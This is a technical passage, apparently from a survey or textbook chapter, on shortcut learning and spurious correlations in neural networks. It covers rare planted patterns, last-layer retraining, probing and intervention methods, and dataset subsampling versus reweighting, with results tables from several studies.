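A planted correlation need not be common. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class, leaving the other 50,000 or 60,000 images as they were. The pattern was either a small mark, such as a square in the corner, or faint to strong random noise across the whole image. To measure what a network had learned, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the probability of the target class $c$ by more than a threshold $\epsilon$:

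$$\text{spurious score} = \text{share of test images } x \text{ with } f_c(x + \text{pattern}) - f_c(x) > \epsilon$$

With ten classes, they set $\epsilon$ to 0.1.

For the strongest noise pattern, scores rose significantly between zero and three planted examples on all three datasets and for both target classes tested. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had higher scores than small marks, consistent with the results on availability. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all networks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the planted rule.

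This only appears to contradict the theory that networks learn common features first. A pattern in only three images can still predict the label perfectly because, unlike the background in Waterbirds, it has no counterexamples in the training set.

Memorisation and shortcut learning also overlap in this result. The network learns the pattern from one to three images, much as it would memorise them, but the pattern then changes its answers on images it has never seen. Yang and colleagues call this partial memorisation. They cite an example from Leino and Fredrikson (2020), in which a face classifier trained on a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for anyone photographed against pink. This is a privacy risk as well as an error, because an outsider could use it to infer that the photograph was in the training set.

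Because noise patterns are artificial, Yang and colleagues repeated the test with natural cues. They used 55,838 photographs labelled by object and by setting, such as autumn, grass or water. For each trial, they removed all images of one setting from the training data and put back a few that showed the same kind of object. They then counted how often a pretrained ResNet-50 predicted that object for other photographs with the same setting. Ten images, less than 0.02% of the data, had a significant effect in five of nine trials, so a rare natural coincidence can create a shortcut but doesn't reliably do so.

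### Ranking the features of text

Researchers have since run the design on text, at a scale that lets them rank features against one another. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, as a classifier with two labels. In one comparison, every training passage with the first label was computer code with Spanish text, and every passage with the second was English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the classifier sorted the passages by language, not by whether they contained code.

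The researchers did this for 37 features, including the use of capital letters, hedging, medical subject matter and false statements. Of the possible pairs, 663 made valid contests, and training each pair both ways round (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose) gave 1,326. For features $A$ and $B$, the outcome $D(A,B)$ is the average log-odds, over the two kinds of test passage, of the label that $A$ calls for. It is positive if the classifier follows $A$ and negative if it follows $B$. The researchers then looked for a single number per feature, its strength $s$, such that

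$$D(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game.

A single number per feature, its strength, was usually enough to predict which of two features would win. Using strengths fitted without a given pair, the researchers correctly predicted the winner in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, and in 96.5% for a probe on the unchanged model's activations, averaged over the passage. The strengths depend on the training method as much as on the feature, and those for fine-tuning and for probes were only weakly correlated. For the probe, a feature's strength was close to how much it shifted the average activations. Fine-tuned models also relied on features that had little effect on those averages, such as a short string of characters inserted in the text.

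Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while false statements, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest. If the lies in a training set share a distinctive style, a classifier trained to detect lies will probably detect the style. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned classifier rely more on that feature but barely affected the probe.

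Some pairs of features don't fit a simple ranking. When confident, happy passages had one label and hedged, sad ones had the other, the fine-tuned model learned mood. When the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy, it learned confidence. The researchers could not explain such reversals. They also had AI systems write the passages and run most of the experiments, and they did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong.

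### Robots that follow the scenery

A robot that follows spoken or written instructions is an especially clear test case because the instruction states the task. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. In training, each of two instructions always came with its own visual cue. On a real robot, for example, "left" came with a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and "right" with a green cup and no towel. At test time, the researchers paired each instruction with the other's cue.

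They define the shortcut rate as the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. A trial can also fail for other reasons, so the last column below gives the trials that were neither successes nor shortcuts.

| Setting and cue | Model | Success, training pairs | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, camera angle | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
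| | $\pi_0$ | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Simulator, background | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| | $\pi_0$ | 94% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Real robot, cup and towel | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% | 25% |
| | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Success on the training pairs did not show how a model would behave on crossed ones. In the background test, SmolVLA and $\pi_0$ had nearly the same success rate on familiar pairs, and both almost always failed on crossed pairs. $\pi_0$ carried out the wrong task every time. SmolVLA never did, and may have started the right task but failed to complete the movement in an unfamiliar scene. A model can therefore have a low shortcut rate without being robust, and its low success rate does not prove that it used a shortcut.

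The models in each setting learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone don't determine whether a network takes the shortcut. On the real robot, replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with an earlier version (SmolVLA-V1) raised the shortcut rate from 27.5% to 100%, although each figure comes from a single training run. Even the vision-language model with the highest average benchmark score among those Gerigk and colleagues tried in the simulator produced a robot model with a high shortcut rate.

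The researchers also tried to remove the shortcut by training an extra classifier to predict the task from the visual features, while training the visual part of the network to make that prediction harder. For $\pi_0$ in the camera-angle test, the shortcut rate fell from 99% to zero and success on crossed trials rose from zero to 48%. These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit, since the researchers chose the strength of the intervention partly by its effect on crossed trials. The method was also less reliable for a related model, $\pi_{0.5}$, where one of three runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%.

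Even after successful training of this kind, a new probe could still decode the task from the visual features. The cue no longer controlled the robot's movements, but it was still present in the network. Counting successes and shortcuts could not have shown this.

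## What biased networks hold in their hidden layers

When Gerigk and colleagues trained a robot model to stop following its visual cue, a probe could still read the cue from the network. A network can therefore encode information that its answers don't depend on, and this may also happen with the core feature. A network that labels a gull in a forest as a landbird may never have learned to recognise gulls, or it may recognise the gull well but give the forest more weight. The first failure lies in the representation, the numbers $f_j(x)$ that the hidden layers compute. The second lies in the weights $w_j$ that the last layer gives those numbers, and it is much easier to repair.

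### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested for the second failure by changing only the weights $w_j$. They call their procedure deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network by ERM on the biased training set.
2. Freeze the hidden layers and discard the last layer.
3. Take a held-out set and drop examples at random until all groups are equally large, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
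4. Compute the representation of each remaining example and fit a new last layer to these representations by logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

With $m$ balanced examples, step 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\Big(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot f(x_i) + b)}\Big) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features. Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results from held-out examples than from reused training examples. This is probably because the network already fits its training examples, including the minority ones it may have memorised, so they provide little evidence of which features work on new images.

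| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and the shortcut is negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and the shortcut is any mention of certain social groups. Average accuracy falls because it weights each group of examples by its share of the training data, where the shortcut helps.

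Refitting the last layer shows that the representation contains the core feature, but not that the original network used it. To check whether it did, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the original last layer and replaced the background of each Waterbirds test image with plain grey.

| Training data | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
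| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the background removed, the biased networks classified birds almost as well as the unbiased one, even when they had never seen a counterexample in training. This seems to conflict with *ExMap*, where removing the backgrounds cut accuracy to 44.2%. The two tests may have filled in the background differently, and an unfamiliar fill can reduce a network's accuracy.

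The network trained on grey backgrounds (last row of the table) could not learn to use the background as a shortcut, yet it did only slightly better on ordinary test images than the network trained on the 95% mix. Some worst-group errors may therefore come from backgrounds that distract a network, even if it has not learned to use them as a shortcut.

In the first version of the paper, Kirichenko and colleagues also looked at how bird and background combine. They found that the network's score for an image is close to the sum of its score for the bird alone and its score for the background alone. Suppose a gull adds 2 to the score for "waterbird", the sea adds 3 and a forest subtracts 3. The gull then scores 5 over the sea, 2 on grey and $-1$ in the forest, so the network gets it wrong only in the forest. With scores that add up like this, the remedy is to shrink the background's contribution,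 and a new last layer can do that if the two contributions come from different numbers in the representation. (The XOR simulations in which some neurons picked up the signal and others kept the shortcut would be an especially easy case.)

### What pretraining supplies

The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so their bird features may have come from that pretraining. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) measured how much it contributed in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds, and fitted only a last layer to balanced Waterbirds images. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Training the hidden layers on Waterbirds as well raised this to 92.9%.

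For a larger convolutional network, ConvNeXt Large, the two figures were 94% and 94.3%. That network had trained on a bigger version of ImageNet that has separate classes for many of the Waterbirds species. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features, which seems right. Training on the dataset itself mattered more on CelebA, where the best network without it reached 88.3% and the best with it reached 92.2%.

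Architecture affected worst-group accuracy mostly through the network's general quality. Across 78 networks trained on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after refitting rose roughly in line with average accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues found no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

They also refitted networks trained with methods designed for robustness, such as group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ERM. After refitting, group DRO reached 90% and ERM 91.1%. Group DRO had therefore learned a better last layer but not a better representation, and the other robust methods they tried gave similar results. Refitting also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images where the test images were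 newer than the training ones.

Similarly, with some of these methods, worst-group accuracy fell during a single training run, but accuracy after refitting hardly changed. The networks had presumably put more weight on the shortcut late in training without losing the core feature.

### Missing or misweighted

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining. In their "Dominoes" images, the top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut, and the bottom half shows the object to be classified. In the hardest version, the two halves always match in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images where they match only half the time.

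| Bottom half | Biased network | After refitting | Network trained on the bottom half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7 or 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Coat or dress | 0% | 90% | 97% |
| Car or truck | 0% | 62% | 90% |

All three biased networks fail completely, but for different reasons. The network for digits has the core feature and ignores it. The network for cars and trucks has mostly not learned it, since guessing would give about 50%. One way to put this on a scale is to take the accuracy after refitting, $R$, and compare it with the accuracy of guessing, $G$, and of a network trained without the shortcut, $U$:

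$$\text{share of the core feature that is readable} = \frac{R - G}{U - G}$$

This gives a share of 98% for the digits, 85% for the clothes and 30% for the vehicles. A core feature is misweighted if the share is close to 100% but the network still fails, and missing if the share is close to 0%. When 1% of the training images broke the match between the halves, accuracy on cars and trucks after refitting rose from 62% to 81%. When 5% of the images did, it reached 90%. A few counterexamples can evidently be enough for a network to learn a feature, even if its answers don't yet follow that feature.

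The measure depends on using a linear readout. Two inputs fully determine their XOR, yet no linear readout can recover it from them. Likewise, the pixels of a photograph determine the bird's species, but nobody would say that raw pixels represent it. A more powerful readout might compute a "missing" feature from scratch. A linear readout is the natural standard because the network's own last layer is linear.

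Texture bias seems to lie partly in the last layer and partly in the layers below it. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ordinary ImageNet network on the repainted images of Geirhos and colleagues, the share of answers based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gives 81%.

### Tracing the shortcut layer by layer

Last-layer refitting divides a network at only one point, whereas Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, cut each network into six blocks, the last of which was the final linear layer. They prepared a clean and a skewed version of each training set. In the clean Waterbirds set, every bird had a random background. For the skewed set, they replaced 127 in 128 of these images with versions whose background matched the label. They made similar pairs from CelebA and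 from CIFAR-10, where the shortcut was a handwritten digit blended strongly into the corner of the image.

Take the cut just before the last layer. Let $\text{er}(r, \ell)$ be the error on clean test images of a network whose hidden layers learned from data $r$ and whose last layer learned from data $\ell$, with $c$ for clean and $s$ for skewed. The damage done by the shortcut is $\text{er}(s,s) - \text{er}(c,c)$. Tsoy and Konstantinov define two quantities for the hidden layers:

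$$\text{encoding} = \text{er}(s,s) - \text{er}(c,s) \qquad\qquad \text{forgetting} = \text{er}(s,c) - \text{er}(c,c)$$

Encoding is the part of the damage that disappears when the hidden layers are clean, even though the last layer still learns from skewed data. Forgetting is the part that remains when only the last layer is clean. Moving the boundary between clean and biased blocks shows how much each block contributes to encoding and forgetting. The researchers trained the mixed networks in parallel with the original ones so that the swapped blocks could adapt at every step, as in normal training.

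ResNet-18 on Waterbirds had an error of 2.1% when trained on clean data and 18.2% when trained on skewed data, a difference of 16.1 points. Combining hidden layers trained on skewed data with a last layer trained on clean data removed 67% of that difference, which would bring the error down to about 7.4%. Combining hidden layers trained on clean data with a last layer trained on skewed data added only 0.4% of the difference. A last layer trained on skewed data therefore does very little harm unless the hidden layers were also trained on skewed data.

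The next table gives the share of the encoding that occurs in the first three blocks and the share of the damage that a clean last layer removes.

| Network | Encoding in first three blocks: CIFAR-10 | Waterbirds | CelebA | Removed by clean last layer: CIFAR-10 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (transformer) | 81% | 51% | 16% | 81% | 69% | 85% |
| ResNet-18 | 39% | 37% | 7% | 76% | 67% | 80% |
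| VGG-11 | 19% | 33% | 13% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 25% | 5% | 81% | 80% | 88% |

The transformer encoded the shortcuts earlier than the convolutional networks did, most clearly for the digit in the corner. All four networks encoded gender in CelebA late, mostly in the fifth block. Comparing blocks across architectures is only approximate because Tsoy and Konstantinov divided the convolutional networks at the points where the image shrinks, but divided the middle of the transformer into four equal parts.

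Tsoy and Konstantinov emphasise that the shortcut is spread over the whole network. One skewed block among clean ones did little damage, at most about 10% of the total on CIFAR-10. But the right half of the table supports Kirichenko and colleagues too, because changing the last layer alone removes between two thirds and nine tenths of the damage. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute that share of the "forgetting" to the last layer. The term is odd, since information that a new last layer can recover was never lost. The rest of the damage is in the representation. On Waterbirds, this remaining deficit is larger than the one Kirichenko and colleagues found, perhaps because the skewed set contains far fewer counterexamples than the usual 5%.

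### Scoring single neurons

A finer approach asks which neurons respond to the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, used Grad-CAM, a technique that draws a heatmap of the image regions that most affect a chosen neuron. They kept only the strongest part of each heatmap and measured how much of it fell on the spurious region, such as the background. For neuron $i$ and $N$ images, the neuron spurious score is

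$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\sum b_{ij} \odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}$$

where $b_{ij}$ is 1 at the pixels in the strong part of the heatmap and 0 elsewhere, $m_j$ is 1 on the spurious region and 0 elsewhere, and the sums run over pixels. A score of 0.8 means that, on average, 80% of the neuron's focus lies on the spurious region.

Besides Waterbirds, the researchers used ISIC, a collection of skin photographs for detecting cancer. Nearly half of the benign images contain a coloured patch next to the lesion, and none of the malignant training images do. For the test, they inserted patches into malignant images. ResNet-18 classified only 37% of these as malignant.

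In the last hidden layer of that network, scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Switching off all neurons with a score above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant images with patches only from 37% to 40%. Refitting the last layer helped far more but barely changed the scores.

| Network and data | Worst group, before | Worst group, after refitting | Mean score, before | Mean score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
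| ResNet-18, ISIC | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The refit set 80% of ResNet-18's last-layer weights to zero on ISIC but evidently did not target the neurons that respond to the patch. Le and colleagues conclude that refitting changes how neurons combine but does not remove the shortcut. Their earlier paper, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), also found that refitted networks remain susceptible to spurious correlations. A method that prunes connections throughout the network gave about the same worst-group accuracy as refitting, 73%, with a mean score of only 0.18. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate on the worst group while their neurons respond to different parts of the image.

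The score measures where a neuron's heatmap falls, which is only loosely related to how much the network relies on the shortcut. On ISIC, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 had a lower mean score than ResNet-18 but a much lower worst-group accuracy. The scores are also hard to compare between datasets. A randomly placed heatmap would have an average score equal to the share of the image that the spurious region covers. That share is small for a coloured patch but more than half for a typical Waterbirds background, so a score of 0.45 on Waterbirds may mean that the neurons respond more to the bird than to the background.

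Le and colleagues found clear shortcut neurons in the convolutional network but not in the transformer, whose heatmaps were more spread out. They suggest that this spread explains the transformer's low scores, since each attention layer can combine information from the whole image. This explanation fits ISIC, where the patches are small, better than Waterbirds, where a spread-out heatmap should mostly cover background. Le and colleagues also found attention heads in the transformer that linked the lesion to the coloured patch, so those heads mixed the two features.

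Le and colleagues pruned the convolutional network ResNet-18 to 80% of its weights, using training images that included no benign lesions with patches to choose which weights to keep. Afterwards, patches affected the network's predictions much less. But accuracy on malignant images without patches fell from 57% to 49%, which suggests that some of the connections that responded to patches had also helped to detect cancer.

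### How a probe can mislead

Refitting the last layer is a form of probing, so a good result shows only that the activations contain the property. The network's original last layer may still give it zero weight.

Even an untrained network can pass such a test. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) used a network with random weights and could still read one property of the input with at least 98% accuracy, because the property was the value of one input number and the random layers had passed it on. A probe result therefore means little without a baseline, such as the same probe on a network that is untrained or has only been pretrained. Izmailov and colleagues' 88.2% is such a baseline for Waterbirds.

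Researchers sometimes go further and treat the feature that dominates a representation as the one that matters most to the network. Lampinen and colleagues tested this assumption by giving two features exactly equal roles. Their network received 32 zeros and ones and had one output for each feature. The easy feature was a single input number. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other input numbers was odd. After training, the network computed both perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explains:

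$$R_f^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\lVert W_f^* f_i - \phi(I_i)\rVert^2}{\lVert \phi(I_i)\rVert^2}\right]$$

Here $\phi(I_i)$ is the representation of input $I_i$, $f_i$ is the feature's value, and $W_f^*$ is the best linear prediction of the representation from that value.

The easy feature explained far more of the variation than the hard one. A small calculation shows how this can happen without any difference in accuracy. Suppose each feature is $+1$ or $-1$, and the representation is

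$$\phi = 3e\,u + h\,v$$

where $e$ is the easy feature, $h$ is the hard feature, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The easy feature then accounts for 90% of the variance ($3^2$ out of $3^2 + 1^2$), but a linear readout recovers both features perfectly.

Plots of representations can hide a feature that accounts for little of the variation. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted their network's two main directions of variation, they saw two clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. When they kept only those two directions, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly but could only guess the hard one, which needed at least four directions. Le and colleagues made similar plots for their biased networks and found that images clustered largely by background or patch. Such clusters show that the shortcut accounts for much of the variation, but a network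 with them can still compute the core feature perfectly.

The size of a feature's share also depended on factors unrelated to its role. Features that the network learned earlier had larger shares, as did those that occurred more often in the training data. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the ones output first tended to have larger shares. Convolutional networks without residual connections (which let a layer's input bypass the layer) represented colour most strongly, while ResNets, which have these connections, represented shape most strongly, even though both kinds learned colour fastest. The pattern isn't universal, since with certain optimisers and with dropout, the hard feature could end up with a slightly larger share.

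### Testing use by intervention

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change something and see whether its output changes. They can change the input, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the grey backgrounds. They can switch off part of the network, which is called ablation, as Le and colleagues did with high-scoring neurons. They can also use activation patching, which means running the network on two inputs and copying some activations from one run into the other.

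Two Waterbirds images of the same gull, one over the sea ($x$) and one in a forest ($x'$), show how patching works. If copying a neuron's activation from the sea image into the forest run turns the answer from "landbird" to "waterbird", that neuron carries information about the background that the network uses. In the last hidden layer, the effect is exact. Copying neuron $j$ changes the score by $w_j\,(f_j(x) - f_j(x'))$, and these changes add up to the entire difference between the two images:

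$$\sum_j w_j f_j(x) - \sum_j w_j f_j(x') = \sum_j w_j\,\big(f_j(x) - f_j(x')\big)$$

A probe for the background depends only on the feature differences $f_j(x) - f_j(x')$, while the network's answer also depends on the last-layer weights $w_j$. Refitting the last layer changes the weights but not the differences, so a refitted network can be robust and still encode the background.

Lampinen and colleagues intervened on a representation by taking the average difference between the activations when a feature was present and when it was absent, then adding a multiple of that difference to the activations for each test input. Pushing the activations along the easy feature's direction could flip the network's answer about that feature on every input without changing any answer about the hard feature. Pushing along the hard feature's direction likewise flipped only the answers about the hard feature,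 unless the push was extremely large. This shows that the network used each direction for its own feature. Flipping the hard feature took a smaller push, as the calculation above would predict, since there a push has to exceed 3 to move an input across the boundary for the easy feature but only 1 for the hard feature.

Interventions can mislead too. Kirichenko and colleagues blanked the top half of the Dominoes images to see whether networks would then use the bottom half. The networks trained with a perfect correlation still had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, even for the digits that a refitted last layer could classify with 99% accuracy. An empty top half looks more like a 1 than a 0 because it has few white pixels, so the networks could still answer from it. Ablation has the opposite weakness, because if several neurons carry the same shortcut, switching off a few of them may change little.

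Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that findings about a network's internal workings could count as evaluation, alongside test scores, if they met three standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove it wrong. It should also be reproducible across repeated runs and new kinds of input, and predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They assess four families of methods and find that none clearly meets all three standards. They rate probing as reproducible, but only "maybe" falsifiable and "maybe" predictive.

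A hypothetical translation model shows why it is hard to tell what a neuron detects. Suppose that every doctor in the training text is male and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish. It might detect doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might detect men, in which case the model is working as intended. An intervention can't settle this on text like the training data, because switching off the neuron has the same effect under either interpretation. Only sentences about female doctors, or about men in other professions, could distinguish the two interpretations.

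Their position paper reports no experiments, but the same problem arises with a neuron that responds to gulls over the sea. On the majority images of Waterbirds, the neuron could be detecting either the bird or the water, so researchers have to test it on images where the bird and background don't match before naming what it detects. The claim that a biased network has the core feature but underweights it better meets these standards. It predicts that retraining the last layer will raise worst-group accuracy, and a failure to do so would be evidence against it. On Dominoes, the prediction held for coats and dresses but largely failed for cars and trucks.

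## How training data can favour either outcome

Breaking the match between the two halves of the Dominoes car and truck images in 5% of the training set was enough for the network to learn a core feature it had otherwise mostly missed. People who build a training set can influence what a network learns by removing examples, weighting some more heavily, editing them or collecting new ones.

### What makes a shortcut attractive

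Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analysed the start of training in a very wide network with separate parts for the core and the spurious feature. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and let $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$ be the strengths of the two features, meaning how readily the network picks each one up. Majority examples push the network towards the shortcut and minority examples push it away, so the net push is proportional to $\alpha - (1-\alpha) = 2\alpha - 1$. The margin of a minority example then starts to change at the rate

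$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\beta^c - \beta^s(2\alpha - 1)\big]$$

If $\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$, the network initially misclassifies minority examples. In Waterbirds, $\alpha$ is 0.95, so this happens if the background is more than 1.11 times as strong as the bird. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the background must be more than twice as strong, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ no background strength is enough. Fazla and Hashemi treat the strengths as unknown, so nobody can check the condition on real photographs in advance.

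Minority examples can still correct the network later, unless it memorises them. In the earlier comparison of weight norms, memorising $k$ exceptions contributed $4k/D$, so memorisation requires a larger norm when there are more exceptions, and a smaller one when each has more detail of its own (a larger $D$).

That calculation holds only if the counterexamples all differ. A network can store a hundred copies of one photograph in the same weights as a single copy. Counterexamples are also less useful if they have something else in common. If every waterbird on land stood in front of the same bamboo, a network could keep the background rule and add bamboo as a second shortcut.

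### Removing majority examples

The simplest way to weaken a shortcut is to discard majority examples. If a training set has $m$ counterexamples and keeps them all, bringing the agreement down to $\alpha$ leaves

$$N = \frac{m}{1-\alpha}$$

examples in total. The table applies several schemes to Waterbirds. Its last column is $1/(2\alpha-1)$, the number of times stronger than the bird the background must be to dominate early training.

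| Training set | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Total | Background matches | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 4,795 | 95% | 1.1 |
| Half of majority removed | 1,749 | 184 | 56 | 529 | 2,518 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Nine tenths removed | 350 | 184 | 56 | 106 | 696 | 66% | 3.2 |
| Classes equal | 1,057 | 56 | 56 | 1,057 | 2,226 | 95% | 1.1 |
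| Each class split evenly | 184 | 184 | 56 | 56 | 480 | 50% | None is enough |
| All groups equal | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 224 | 50% | None is enough |

Removing half of the majority barely weakens the correlation. Discarding landbirds at random until the classes are equal doesn't weaken it at all, and removes on average 128 of the 184 landbirds on water. Making all four groups equal also removes 128 of them, because every group has to shrink to the size of the smallest.

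Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on subsets of Waterbirds. Two of their baselines help separate the effect of the correlation's strength from the effect of the number of counterexamples. One selects images at random, so the background still matches the bird in about 95% of them, but there are fewer counterexamples. The other uses group labels to keep all 240 counterexamples and fills the rest of the subset with randomly chosen images from the majority groups. The total number of weight updates was the same throughout.

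| Images | Random subset: counterexamples | Random subset: worst group | All 240 kept: background matches | All 240 kept: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 24 | 62.2% | 50% | 92.7% |
| 959 | 48 | 73.4% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 1,918 | 96 | 75.5% | 87% | 86.6% |
| 2,877 | 144 | 78.0% | 92% | 83.5% |
| 3,836 | 192 | 79.4% | 94% | 81.5% |
| 4,795 | 240 | 81.2% | 95% | 81.2% |

More data helped the worst group in the random subsets, where it added more counterexamples. When a subset already included every counterexample, each addition of majority images lowered performance on the worst group. A tenth of the data, chosen to include every counterexample, beat the full set by more than 11 points.

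*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for such a gain. It proves that when data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common, discarding data to balance the groups lowers the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier. With such data, a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these determine where the max-margin boundary lies.

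### Why reweighting can fade

Reweighting keeps every example but draws those from small groups more often, so that each batch has equal numbers from each group on average. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared reweighting with subsampling on four datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of training settings, ran each five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The last column below gives the change in average worst-group accuracy when they allowed only weak regularisation, with no early stopping and a small penalty on the weights.

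| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Change with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | −9.4 |
| Subsampled classes | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | −8.5 |
| Reweighted classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | −6.5 |
| Subsampled groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | −1.5 |
| Reweighted groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | −12.0 |

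Reweighting and subsampling by group did about equally well with careful tuning, but only subsampling kept its advantage without it. (Tuning also explains why ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues found after 300 passes.)

The max-margin solution explains the difference in the linear case. Giving an example more weight in the loss doesn't change the margin it has to reach, so a classifier that fits every example ends up with the same solution whatever the weights, as long as they are all positive. Reweighting amounts to adding identical copies of the minority examples, and memorising copies takes no extra capacity.

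In the earlier linear example, $\gamma = 5$, $D = 1000$, and there were 900 majority and 100 minority examples. Solving for the smallest weights gives a core contribution of 0.28 to each margin and a shortcut contribution of 0.56. On new minority examples the shortcut points to the wrong label, so their average margin is $0.28 - 0.56 = -0.28$, and most predictions are wrong. Reweighting changes none of these numbers once training has converged. Subsampling to 100 examples per group reduces the shortcut contribution to zero, but the core contribution also falls, to 0.17, because so few examples can be memorised with small weights. With 500 examples in each group the core contribution would be 0.5, so discarding data weakens the model's use of the core feature.

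Reweighting can still work if training stops early. The best reweighted run on Waterbirds stopped after three passes. If each pass is 4,795 draws, training had by then drawn about 64% of the landbirds on land at least once, and each waterbird on land about 64 times. Idrissi and colleagues point out that early-stopped reweighting therefore resembles subsampling. Their proof covers only linear models, but deep networks seem to behave similarly, judging by the last column of the table.

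Subsampling takes 5 minutes per pass, compared with 33 for reweighting by group, but it can discard a lot of useful data. In MultiNLI, only 7% of the training pairs contain the negation words that act as the shortcut, yet equalising all six groups leaves just 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Neither balancing method gained much there, whereas a loss that uses group labels reached 78.0%. On Waterbirds, the 480-image balanced subset gave a higher worst-group accuracy than Fazla and Hashemi's group-reweighted network (92.7% compared with 90.0%) but a lower average accuracy (93.7% compared with 98.2%).

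### The examples that teach the shortcut

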